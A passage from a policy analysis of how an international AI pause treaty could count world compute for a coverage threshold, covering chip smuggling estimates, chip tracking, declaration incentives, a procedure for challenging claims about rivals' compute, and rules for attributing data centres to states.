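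Inspectors would also have to do more under a share trigger than under the nuclear treaty. The IAEA could report a state for an incomplete declaration without knowing how much was missing, but coverage can't be calculated without a figure for the missing amount. The pause treaty therefore has to specify which figure to use during a dispute. If A refuses to open a suspected site, the treaty body could add its own estimate of the site's compute to A's total. A would then gain nothing by refusing, as long as the estimate was about right.

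### How many chips are already off the books

The best evidence on hidden compute comes from estimates of how many restricted American chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its estimate to 2025. Epoch AI published a larger model in April 2026.

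| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These three studies agree more closely than independent studies would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

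Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled compute in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that figure up to account for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median guess is that about a quarter has been detected, but it gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

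A more recent estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, without giving a range. At the world average of about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would be over 2 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range. Smuggling during 2026 could explain part of the difference, as could counting the power used for cooling.

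In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner likens one estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. A state could house that many chips in just a few undeclared buildings.

Some governments may know about such stock and still not report it. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) summarises a press report that China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group that helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. Declaring those chips would mean admitting to the operation. In other cases, a government might have trouble finding out about the chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

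A treaty might get more smuggled chips declared by offering an amnesty, so that owners face no export-control penalties for chips their state reports by a deadline. The United States would be rewarding smugglers, and it would have to promise not to use the declarations as a list of targets, because a truthful declaration would otherwise give evidence to a rival's prosecutors.

### Tracking chips from the factory

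Scher and colleagues propose moving existing chips into monitored facilities and tracking each new chip from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work.

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips through audited sites and mutual transparency between the United States and China, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary. The same summary reports that the plan assumes the verification technology would take one or two years to develop and that untrackable compute would not become feasible for about ten years.

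The target also depends on ordinary computers being unable to replace AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and notes that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this argument, but a state could hardly use even 5% of the world's phones and computers in secret.

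A tracking system that reached 98.5% would be good enough for most counts. If all the missing 1.5% belonged to outsiders, a true coverage of 78.8% would appear as 80%, so the error could start the pause wrongly only if true coverage was between those two figures. If it all belonged to signatories, the error would matter only if true coverage was between 80% and 80.3%.

Tracking today is nowhere near this accurate. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, twice Plan A's allowance. Chips sold before tracking begins are the hardest to find, but they soon become a small part of the total. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, today's chips will make up about 30% of the world's stock in a year and 9% in two. States that think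 they might want a share trigger later could start registering new chips now, without agreeing to any pause. If they wait until a pause has stopped chip purchases, the untracked chips will remain a large part of the total.

### Making honesty pay

Under the payoffs used earlier, a signatory that hides a unit and keeps training on it avoids a loss of 1 but gives up 0.7 in reduced danger, so it gains 0.3. The treaty can try to cancel this gain by providing that any chip missing from the register after a deadline permanently loses the right to operate. Suppose inspectors find a hidden unit with probability *p*, shut it down, and impose a further loss of *F* on the state. Hiding the unit stops paying when

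*F* > 0.3(1 − *p*)/*p*

If inspectors find a quarter of hidden units, the same proportion as Epoch AI's median guess for smuggling, *F* has to exceed 0.9. If they find a tenth, *F* has to exceed 2.7. In that case, confiscating the hidden unit may not be enough, and the state might also have to lose some of its declared units.

A state that hides compute to prevent the pause altogether is harder to deter. In the case where A values reduced danger at only 0.5 per unit, it would lose 9 if the pause started. It can avoid that entire loss by hiding just over 10 units, a gain of about 0.9 per hidden unit. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, *F* has to be about 2.7, three times what it takes to deter an ordinary cheat. The penalty for falsifying a declaration should be higher if the declaration could decide whether the pause is triggered.

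The threat of losing the right to operate probably works better on companies than on governments. Unlike a secret military laboratory, a cloud company needs customers, and it can't openly rent out chips that have no legal place to run.

The treaty can also use the same figure to set burdens and benefits. The International Monetary Fund does this with its quotas, which determine how much a member pays in, how many votes it has and how much it can normally borrow. In a compute treaty, a state's declared compute could set its votes, its share of new chips or the amount of permitted work it may run. Plan A has a similar incentive, since middle powers would receive a share of compute for joining. If each declared unit brought benefits worth more than 0.3, a signatory would gain more by declaring a unit than by secretly training on it.

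But states may report a higher number when they benefit from it. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, introduced production quotas in 1982, and its members widely expected larger reserves to support a claim to a larger quota. Several then reported large increases in their reserves. Kuwait went from about 67 to 93 billion barrels in 1984, the United Arab Emirates from about 33 to 97 billion in 1986, and Saudi Arabia from about 170 to 255 billion in the late 1980s. None had announced discoveries on that scale.

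It's still unclear how much of this was exaggeration. The foreign companies that ran the fields before nationalisation may have underreported the reserves, and these countries have kept producing large amounts of oil. OPEC also never published a formula that tied quotas to reserves. But the timing is suspicious, as is the fact that the Kuwaiti and Emirati figures then barely changed for more than a decade while both countries kept pumping. Outsiders could not audit the fields, and a member that didn't raise its figure when its neighbours raised theirs risked a smaller share of the total.

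States could overstate their compute in the same way. A state loses nothing by pausing chips that don't exist, so if it receives a benefit for each chip it declares, it has a reason to invent some. But a state can show its chips to inspectors, whereas an oil reserve is an estimate of what is underground. A treaty could therefore apply the pause to every chip a state declares but grant benefits only for chips that inspectors have counted. This rule would shift the temptation from hiding chips, which is hard to detect, to inventing them, which inspectors can catch by asking to see the hardware.

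### States that owe no declaration

Almost everything above depends on the state having joined. A non-signatory has no duty to declare its compute and can refuse inspectors. It also has no treaty rights to lose by hiding compute or benefits to gain by reporting honestly. Yet at an 80% threshold, a change in its compute figure moves the trigger four times as much as an equal change in a signatory's.

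The treaty body would have to estimate that figure from sales records, customs data, power use and intelligence. The smuggling estimates suggest how wide its range might be. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock, Epoch AI's full range is about 1.3% to 7.3%. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that signatories hold 82 units, official records show outsiders holding 16, and another 1.3 to 7.3 have reached outsiders unrecorded. Coverage is then between 77.9% and 82.6%, and nobody can tell whether the pause should start.

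Sales records help least with a non-signatory that makes its own chips, because foreign suppliers' records would leave out a growing part of its stock. When CNAS estimated China's compute, for example, it had to consider Huawei's Ascend chips separately from smuggled ones.

The treaty body could invite outsiders to declare their compute voluntarily. C, which wants its rivals bound, would willingly submit a low figure, and even full access to the sites C chose to show would not prove that it had no others. A high figure is easier to test, because if an outsider claims more compute to block the pause, the treaty body can tell it to show that compute. So the treaty body should not lower its own estimate just because an outsider reports less.

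Chip suppliers have some leverage over non-parties. Scher and colleagues propose a full ban on selling them chips, but a milder rule could let non-parties keep buying if they declared their stock and admitted inspectors. A non-party that depends on imports might accept to keep its supply, but one that can make its own chips, or smuggle in enough, has much less reason to.

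## Checking what states claim about a rival's compute

A state that wants to stop the pause can exaggerate the compute of a rival outside the agreement. If A, B and C have signed, A only has to overstate D's total by just over 2.5 units, and because D hasn't signed, there are no inspectors in D who could contradict the claim.

A state that hasn't signed can use the same claim as an excuse, as C could by saying that it would gladly pause if D weren't so strong. Exaggerating a signatory's compute can instead start the pause early, but that lie is harder to sustain because it has to be four times as large and the signatory can invite inspectors in.

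Many inflated estimates are honest. An analyst working out how much compute D *could* have will reach a higher number than one working out how much it *probably* has, and defence ministries tend to plan around the higher number. An inflated estimate lowers coverage by the same amount whether or not the state meant to deceive, so the treaty's rules shouldn't depend on proving a motive.

### The missile gap

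In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union in those years. The table combines the Association's figures with figures from a 1960 intelligence estimate, as reported in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA.

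| Forecaster | Forecast for | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 |
| CIA, early 1960 | end of 1960 | 36 |
| Actual deployment | end of 1960 | 2 |
| Air Force, 1960 | mid-1961 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | mid-1961 | about 50 |

Bird and Bird found little evidence behind any of the 1960 figures beyond a few flight tests and rough guesses at factory capacity. Part of the error arose because politicians compared the number of missiles analysts projected the Soviets could deploy with the number the United States planned to build. The Pentagon introduced a "probable" figure only in January 1960.

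The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile budget, made the highest forecasts. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, preferred its numbers to those he heard from the Eisenhower administration. The Arms Control Association cautions that it's hard to be sure of anyone's motives. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

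Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed the Soviet test sites but not how many missiles the army had deployed elsewhere. The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the West, reported that very few ICBMs were operational. That September, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to 10–25 launchers (reproduced in the US Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*). The Air Force dissented and said about 50.

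The correction took so long because analysts had to show that there were no other missile sites in Siberia, which was much harder than finding one. Even in September 1961, they thought they had good coverage of only a little over half the likely areas, and the top of their range allowed for sites they had missed. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but were more accurate about ICBMs, so differing assumptions explain some of the American error.

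Satellite images would settle a dispute about compute less conclusively than one about missiles. An analyst can estimate the number of missiles from the launch pads, but a data centre may be half empty or full of old chips.

### Competing estimates of China's AI chips

Governments and companies already argue about a rival's compute. In 2025 Nvidia asked the US government to let it sell more advanced chips to China, and warned that Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, could soon satisfy world demand. In a report that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips that year. The administration approved the sales in December. By then, officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The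 chairman of the House Select Committee on China doubted, in a 2025 committee letter, that China could make the 910C at scale.

Six months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, as Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Like the company that wanted the controls loosened, his office had an interest in the estimate, though it benefited from a low figure rather than a high one.

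Other analysts have made their own estimates. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues against the sales but includes a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* starts from factory capacity and the share of usable chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports shipment counts from the market research firm IDC.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Huawei AI chips |
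|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | Official assessment | At most 200,000 in 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Factory capacity and memory supply | 200,000–300,000 in 2025 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Collected from outside analysts | 1 million in 2025 |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Public projections, doubled for the high case | 400,000–800,000 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | For 2026, memory supply by source | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 |
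| IDC | October 2026 | Shipments in China | Over 300,000 in the first half of 2025; 572,000 in the first half of 2026 |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of five, partly because they measure different things. IDC counted more Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2025 than Kessler thought Huawei could make all year. Both could be right if IDC included weaker models, or chips built from Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei in breach of export controls.

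Die counts can also be mistaken for chip counts, since each 910C needs two dies. McGuire reports SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish far fewer chips for lack of memory. SemiAnalysis also calculated that China's leading chip manufacturer could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Someone who wanted to raise alarm could quote that figure accurately and still mislead, as politicians did with the missile forecasts.

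Nvidia's number for 2025 now looks closer to the truth than Kessler's, despite Nvidia's commercial interest. But Nvidia's warning about world demand didn't follow from that number. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

This disagreement could affect a share trigger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. The total is then about 20 million, so one unit in the running example corresponds to 200,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, Kessler's 200,000 chips come to 0.6 units and Nvidia's million to 3.

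Estimates of one company's output in one year can decide whether the pause starts. Suppose A, B and C have signed, and the outsiders' 18 units include Huawei's 2025 output at Kessler's figure. Coverage is then 82%, and the pause starts. With Nvidia's figure, coverage falls to 80.1%, and the pause only just starts. If the accuser also counts each Huawei chip as a full H100, the million chips become 5 units, coverage falls to 78.5%, and the pause doesn't start.

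Estimates of installed compute also differ. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and the foreign data centres they rent. If every state except China signed, the agreement would cover about 95% of the world's AI compute by that estimate, but 90% by the figure in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Why the accused may not answer

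D could refute an exaggerated claim by showing how much compute it has, but that would reveal how weak it is, where its data centres are, and perhaps which of its chips were smuggled.

If D refuses to say that it has little compute, its silence doesn't suggest that the accusation is true, as it might in many other disputes. D may have other reasons to stay silent, including a wish to look strong. The Soviet Union, for example, kept quiet about having few missiles.

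Huawei executives have both played down and talked up the company's AI chips. In June 2025, Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements in AI chips, according to a Reuters report that the House Select Committee on China cites. By the autumn of 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips had outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures, published about two weeks later, put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, with 34% of the market to Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Xu may have been referring to a later period.

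The problem is worse when a rival benefits from being overestimated. Suppose A claims that D has 13 units, and D lets the claim stand because it wants no pause at all. Neither state has a reason to correct the figure, but B does because it wants the pause to start. The treaty should therefore let any party contest a figure, not only the state it describes.

The accusing state may also need to keep its evidence secret. American intelligence agencies classified their September 1961 estimate Top Secret, and the published text still has gaps where they described their new evidence. A government with a spy in D's chip industry may choose to lose the argument rather than expose the spy.

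### A challenge procedure

A treaty could deal with these claims through a fixed procedure, though no states have yet agreed on one for compute.

The accuser would submit its evidence by a deadline, perhaps 60 days before the count, so that A couldn't produce a frightening estimate the day before and leave no time to check it. The submission should give a probable figure and a highest plausible one, state the unit and the date, and name sites or purchases wherever possible. Inspectors could do very little to check a claim that D has "millions of chips", whereas they could visit a particular campus to test a claim that it holds 500,000 H100-equivalents.

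A technical panel would then compare the claim with independent estimates. Their independence matters more than their number, because a panel that treated each published figure as new evidence could count the same guess several times. Nvidia, for example, took its figures from SemiAnalysis, a think tank, and several banks, and Epoch AI's chip sales data combine Huawei volumes from outside analysts. The panel would do better to commission one estimate based on sales and customs records, another on factory output and memory supply, and a third on electricity use and satellite images.

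The panel also needs members without a stake in the answer. The Arms Control Association points out that the experts who assess threats often work for organisations that benefit from alarming conclusions. The panel can still accept evidence from interested parties if it comes with a method that others can repeat. Nvidia's figure for 2025 shows why excluding all such evidence would go too far.

D could next admit a few inspectors from neutral states to the named campus, on condition that they publish only whether the accusation was correct. Sometimes electricity records would be enough. At the world average power draw per H100-equivalent, 500,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 330 megawatts before cooling. If the campus has a 50-megawatt connection, A's claim is false even if D's chips are several times as efficient as the average. D can show this without revealing how many chips it owns.

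Accusers who are often wrong should face some consequence, or A would have nothing to lose by trying again at every count. The panel could publish a record of past claims and how they turned out, so that a state that was often wrong could lose credibility. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip export controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress by saying things that were very hard to believe. But punishing every mistake would be unwise, because states would keep honest suspicions to themselves.

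### What to count if doubt remains

The procedure won't settle every dispute, so the treaty must specify in advance which figure the count will use. Suppose states A, B and C have signed and together hold 82 units of compute. Four teams estimate the non-signatories' compute at 16, 17, 18 and 19 units, and a fifth team, with close ties to A, estimates 35. The last confirmed figure, from six months ago, is 11.

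| Figure used for outsiders | Coverage | Does the pause start? | Who gains from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 16 | 83.7% | Yes | Outsiders hiding compute to bind their rivals; signatories impatient to start |
| Median, 18 | 82.0% | Yes | No single accuser, but a group with a shared bias can still shift it |
| Mean, 21 | 79.6% | No | Anyone willing to submit an extreme figure |
| Highest, 35 | 70.1% | No | Reluctant signatories; outsiders that want no pause |
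| Last confirmed, 11 | 88.2% | Yes | Fast-growing outsiders that want their rivals bound |

The mean of the estimates is a poor choice, since one wild estimate can block the pause. The median resists that, but it can't correct an error that most estimators share. During the missile gap, even the lowest 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was at least twice the number that most American intelligence agencies believed existed in September 1961.

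If the panel uses the highest figure, the pause starts only when even the lowest estimate of coverage passes the threshold. This gives signatories the best protection against pausing while outsiders hold more compute than anyone realised. It also gives A a veto, unless the panel first throws out estimates that no independent evidence supports. If the panel rejects the 35, the highest remaining figure is 19, coverage is 81.2%, and the pause starts.

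Claims about a signatory such as A need a different default, because counting more compute for A brings the pause closer. The treaty should normally count only the chips that inspectors have confirmed in A. The exception is for suspected sites that A refuses to open, where the panel can add an estimate. D could exploit this exception by accusing A of hiding chips at a military base, which A would probably keep closed even if it had no chips there. The panel should therefore add an estimate only if D's evidence would have been convincing without the refusal.

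Under a continuing trigger, the default should change once the pause begins. If the highest figure always counted, A could end a working pause just by making a plausible accusation. The treaty could start the pause only when every accepted estimate puts coverage at 80% or more, and end it only when every accepted estimate puts coverage below 80%. Estimates on both sides of 80% would then neither start a pause nor end one. With a recount every three months, a false claim that got past the panel could still delay the start, but the panel would have another chance to expose it before the next count.

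## Deciding which state a data centre counts towards

States can agree on how many chips a data centre holds and still disagree about which state they should count towards. The chips may be in one state, belong to a company from another and do work for a firm from a third. The attribution rule settles which state counts them. Under a badly written rule, a state can change its total by signing a lease or setting up a subsidiary. Reassigning one unit from a signatory to a non-signatory lowers the margin by 1, just as shipping the chips there would.

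A treaty could count a data centre's compute towards the state where the chips are located, the owner's home state, the user's home state, or the state that can switch the chips off or cut their supply.

### One data centre under four rules

Suppose 6 of A's 50 units stand in D. A company from A owns them and rents all 6 to a firm from C.

| Attribution rule | State credited with the 6 units | Coverage if A, B and C have signed | Coverage if A, B and D have signed |
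|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | D | 76% | 80% |
| Owner's home state | A | 82% | 80% |
| User's home state | C | 82% | 74% |
| Control | A or D, depending on the definition | 82% or 76% | 80% |

If A, B and C have signed, the pause starts under the owner and user rules but not under the territory rule. If D has signed instead of C, the pause starts under every rule except the user rule. Nobody has lied in either case, so inspectors would find nothing wrong. A state that signed to get credit for signing, but wants no pause, can argue for whichever rule gives the lowest figure.

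Having no rule is worse, because different figures may then follow different methods. Suppose A, B and C have signed. A reports everything its companies own, 50 units, while the treaty body estimates everything on D's soil, 16 units. The 6 units that A's companies own in D are counted twice, so the world total rises to 106. Coverage is then 82/106, or 77.4%, which is too low to trigger the pause, although both A and the treaty body counted honestly.

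The reverse mistake leaves some units uncounted. If A reports only the units on its own territory (44), C reports the units it owns (12), and the treaty body counts only the units D's own companies have bought (10), nobody counts the 6 units, which are all on a non-signatory's territory. The total falls to 94, so coverage is 76/94, or 80.9%, and the pause starts.

### Counting by territory

Location is the easiest fact to check, because inspectors can visit an address and look at its power connection, and the host state can let them in or send police to the site. But public data on location are poor. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't record where the chips are, and its separate map of large data centres covers less than half of the world's compute.

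The choice of rule would affect American companies most. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They often build abroad. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). A territory rule would count those data centres towards the host countries. If the United States signed and a host did not, the chips there would count as unrestrained even though their owner's government was bound.

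The Gulf projects could make this number large. Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025) describes a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42, an Emirati company, and 400,000 to American firms operating there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one common Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, a full year's imports would be about 6 units in the running example, where a unit is 200,000 H100-equivalents. The American firms' chips would make up about 5 of those units, which would count towards the Emirates under a territory rule and towards the United States under an ownership rule. These were still plans in October 2025, and the main campus did not yet have export authorisation for its chips.

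A non-signatory can also exploit a territory rule by putting its compute in a signatory state. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators are expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If Malaysia signed and China did not, Chinese-run data centres in Malaysia would count as restrained. That would be correct if Malaysia stopped its Chinese tenants from training frontier models. But if Malaysia policed only its own companies, China could keep training on compute that counted towards triggering the pause for signatories.

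Data embassies, which are data centres in one state that operate under another state's law, are even harder to assign to a state. Estonia keeps copies of government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the site without Estonia's consent. In 2025, Saudi Arabia consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to commercial data centres, including some that private operators would run under a foreign state's law.

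If Saudi Arabia joined a pause and hosted a data embassy for a state that had not joined, it might report the chips as covered without having any right to see what they were being used for. If other states complained, the guest state could reply that the chips were on Saudi soil. A treaty can close this gap by counting a data embassy as covered only when both the host and the guest have signed.

### Counting by owner

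Counting a data centre towards its owner's state would require sales records and company registers, and would fit the existing data. Epoch AI assigns chips by owner, crediting rented compute to the cloud company rather than the customer, but it does not use strict legal criteria. Some of xAI's data centres have several owners, as will Meta's planned Hyperion site. A treaty would need an exact rule, because companies could rearrange their ownership to change which state a data centre counts towards.

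The simplest trick is to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. The usual answer is to go by the subsidiary's ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, already does this. Its May guidance (BIS, 2026) confirms that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries.

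While that test was in force, Reuters reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). A seller has to trace who owns its customer, and may prefer not to investigate closely.

Joint ventures are harder to assign to a state, because there may be no single parent. Suppose A, B and C have signed, and a company from A sells 35% of its 6-unit site to an investor from D. If the treaty divides the site by shareholding, 2.1 units move to D and coverage falls from 82% to 79.9%. If the treaty counts the whole site towards the majority owner's state, the 35% sale changes nothing, but selling 51% would move all 6 units to D.

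Shareholdings can also reveal little about who runs the machines. Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. In their joint project, G42 owns the data centre infrastructure and Microsoft operates the cloud inside it. For a project of more than $5 billion between Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company HUMAIN, Chavez found no public record of who would own the physical infrastructure. A treaty that counts data centres by owner should therefore treat a site as uncovered until the companies disclose its ownership.

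### Counting by user

If a pause is meant to stop training, it makes sense to count a data centre towards the state whose companies train models there. This can change China's count considerably. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in foreign-owned data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by TechSpot. A rule based on ownership would credit none of this compute to China.

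ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies access about 1 million remotely. With a world total of 20 million, China's share is 14% if remote access counts and 9% if it doesn't. If every state except China signed, coverage would be 86% or 91%, so a 90% trigger would be met only if remote access didn't count towards China's share.

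The remote figure is also the weakest part of the estimate. ChinaTalk puts it between 600,000 and 1.8 million, a range that alone moves coverage from about 88% to 82%. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute served companies based in China.

It isn't always clear who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, but cloud companies also run the two laboratories' models for their own customers. Epoch AI found that including or excluding this work could change its estimates for the laboratories by 10–25%. For OpenAI, which used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 25% is about 2 units in the running example. Most of the companies involved are American, so including this work hardly affects the American total, but a similar arrangement between companies in different countries could decide whether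 a pause starts.

If the treaty counts only current leases, C's firm can also avoid being counted by ending its contract just before the count and renewing it just after. Averaging leases over the previous twelve months would help, because a firm that rented 6 units for eleven months and none in the twelfth would still add 5.5 units to C's total.

### The American rule on remote use

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict who can use chips remotely. Until then, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips that they could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

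The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other states under an American arms embargo. It uses the same ultimate-parent test as the rules on buying chips. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

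Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be more than seven times the threshold.

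The rule adds together data centres that share workloads over a network. To keep one unit of the running example under the threshold, a company would have to spread it over more than 260 unconnected sites, and those sites would be of little use for training one large model. Counting by user is therefore more practical than it first appears, because the treaty can leave out small customers with very little loss.

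Identifying the large customers is harder. The American rule applies when the company sending the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and data centres and exporters are expected to investigate who owns their customers. Tan had warned six months earlier that renters can hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses, and split a training run across several clusters. The same tricks would lower a state's total under a user rule.

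The rule also exempts recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same exemption might make sense in a treaty that counted by user, since running such systems is not frontier training. But a company could then claim, until the count was over, that its chips were running a recommender system.

Restrictions on rentals abroad do not cover data centres inside the United States. Tan pointed out that sales to companies operating there are not exports, and that restricting only foreign rentals might push Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. A user rule for a treaty would have to cover a signatory's own data centres as well as everyone else's.

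The same American document also uses tests of territory and ownership. It requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and exempts companies with American headquarters or parents. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports and the licence applications could help a treaty body, but they go to one government and cover only chips subject to American law.

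Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If many do, the records needed to count compute by user will improve. The leases may also end. If all the remote use in ChinaTalk's central estimate stopped, China's total would fall by about 5 units under a rule that counts compute by user, even though no chips had moved.

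### Counting by control

Crediting compute to the state that can stop it comes closest to what a pause needs, but several states may qualify. In the worked case, D can cut the electricity, A can order its company to shut the site down, and the state where the chip designer is based can block sales of replacement chips.

Power over supply is the weakest of these, because chips already in place keep running. BIS warns data centres that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence that they may "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips more than their use of existing ones. If a treaty accepted power over supply as control, and A's companies designed every chip in the example, A's signature alone would bring coverage to 100% while B, C and D carried on training.

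Stronger forms of control depend on contracts that outsiders often can't read. Chavez expects American licences for the Gulf to require activity logs, audits and inspection rights. Microsoft and G42 have a binding agreement with a joint compliance committee and arbitration in London, but they have not published it. Chavez found no equivalent for the larger Emirati campus. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. That may well be true in diplomacy, but a treaty body can't convert that leverage into an amount of compute to count towards the country.

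It could ask for a demonstration instead, in which A orders a shutdown and inspectors watch the chips stop. Even then, D could seize the building and go from 10 units to 16. A could still claim control after a seizure only if it could disable the chips remotely.

### Ships and their flags

Shipping treaties have long had to count property that can move between states on paper. For the Ballast Water Management Convention's 35% tonnage threshold, each ship counted towards the state whose flag it flew, wherever its owner lived. Liberia had joined the convention, but Panama, whose register was then the world's largest, had not. A Greek owner could therefore raise the parties' share of tonnage by moving a ship from Panama's register to Liberia's, without changing its route.

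By October 2015, 44 states with 32.89% of world tonnage had joined, according to the IMO. Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana followed in November, which led to the near miss. Ships & Ports' *IMO ballast water convention will not come into force in 2016* describes nearly two months of uncertainty that ended only after a data company verified Indonesia's tonnage.

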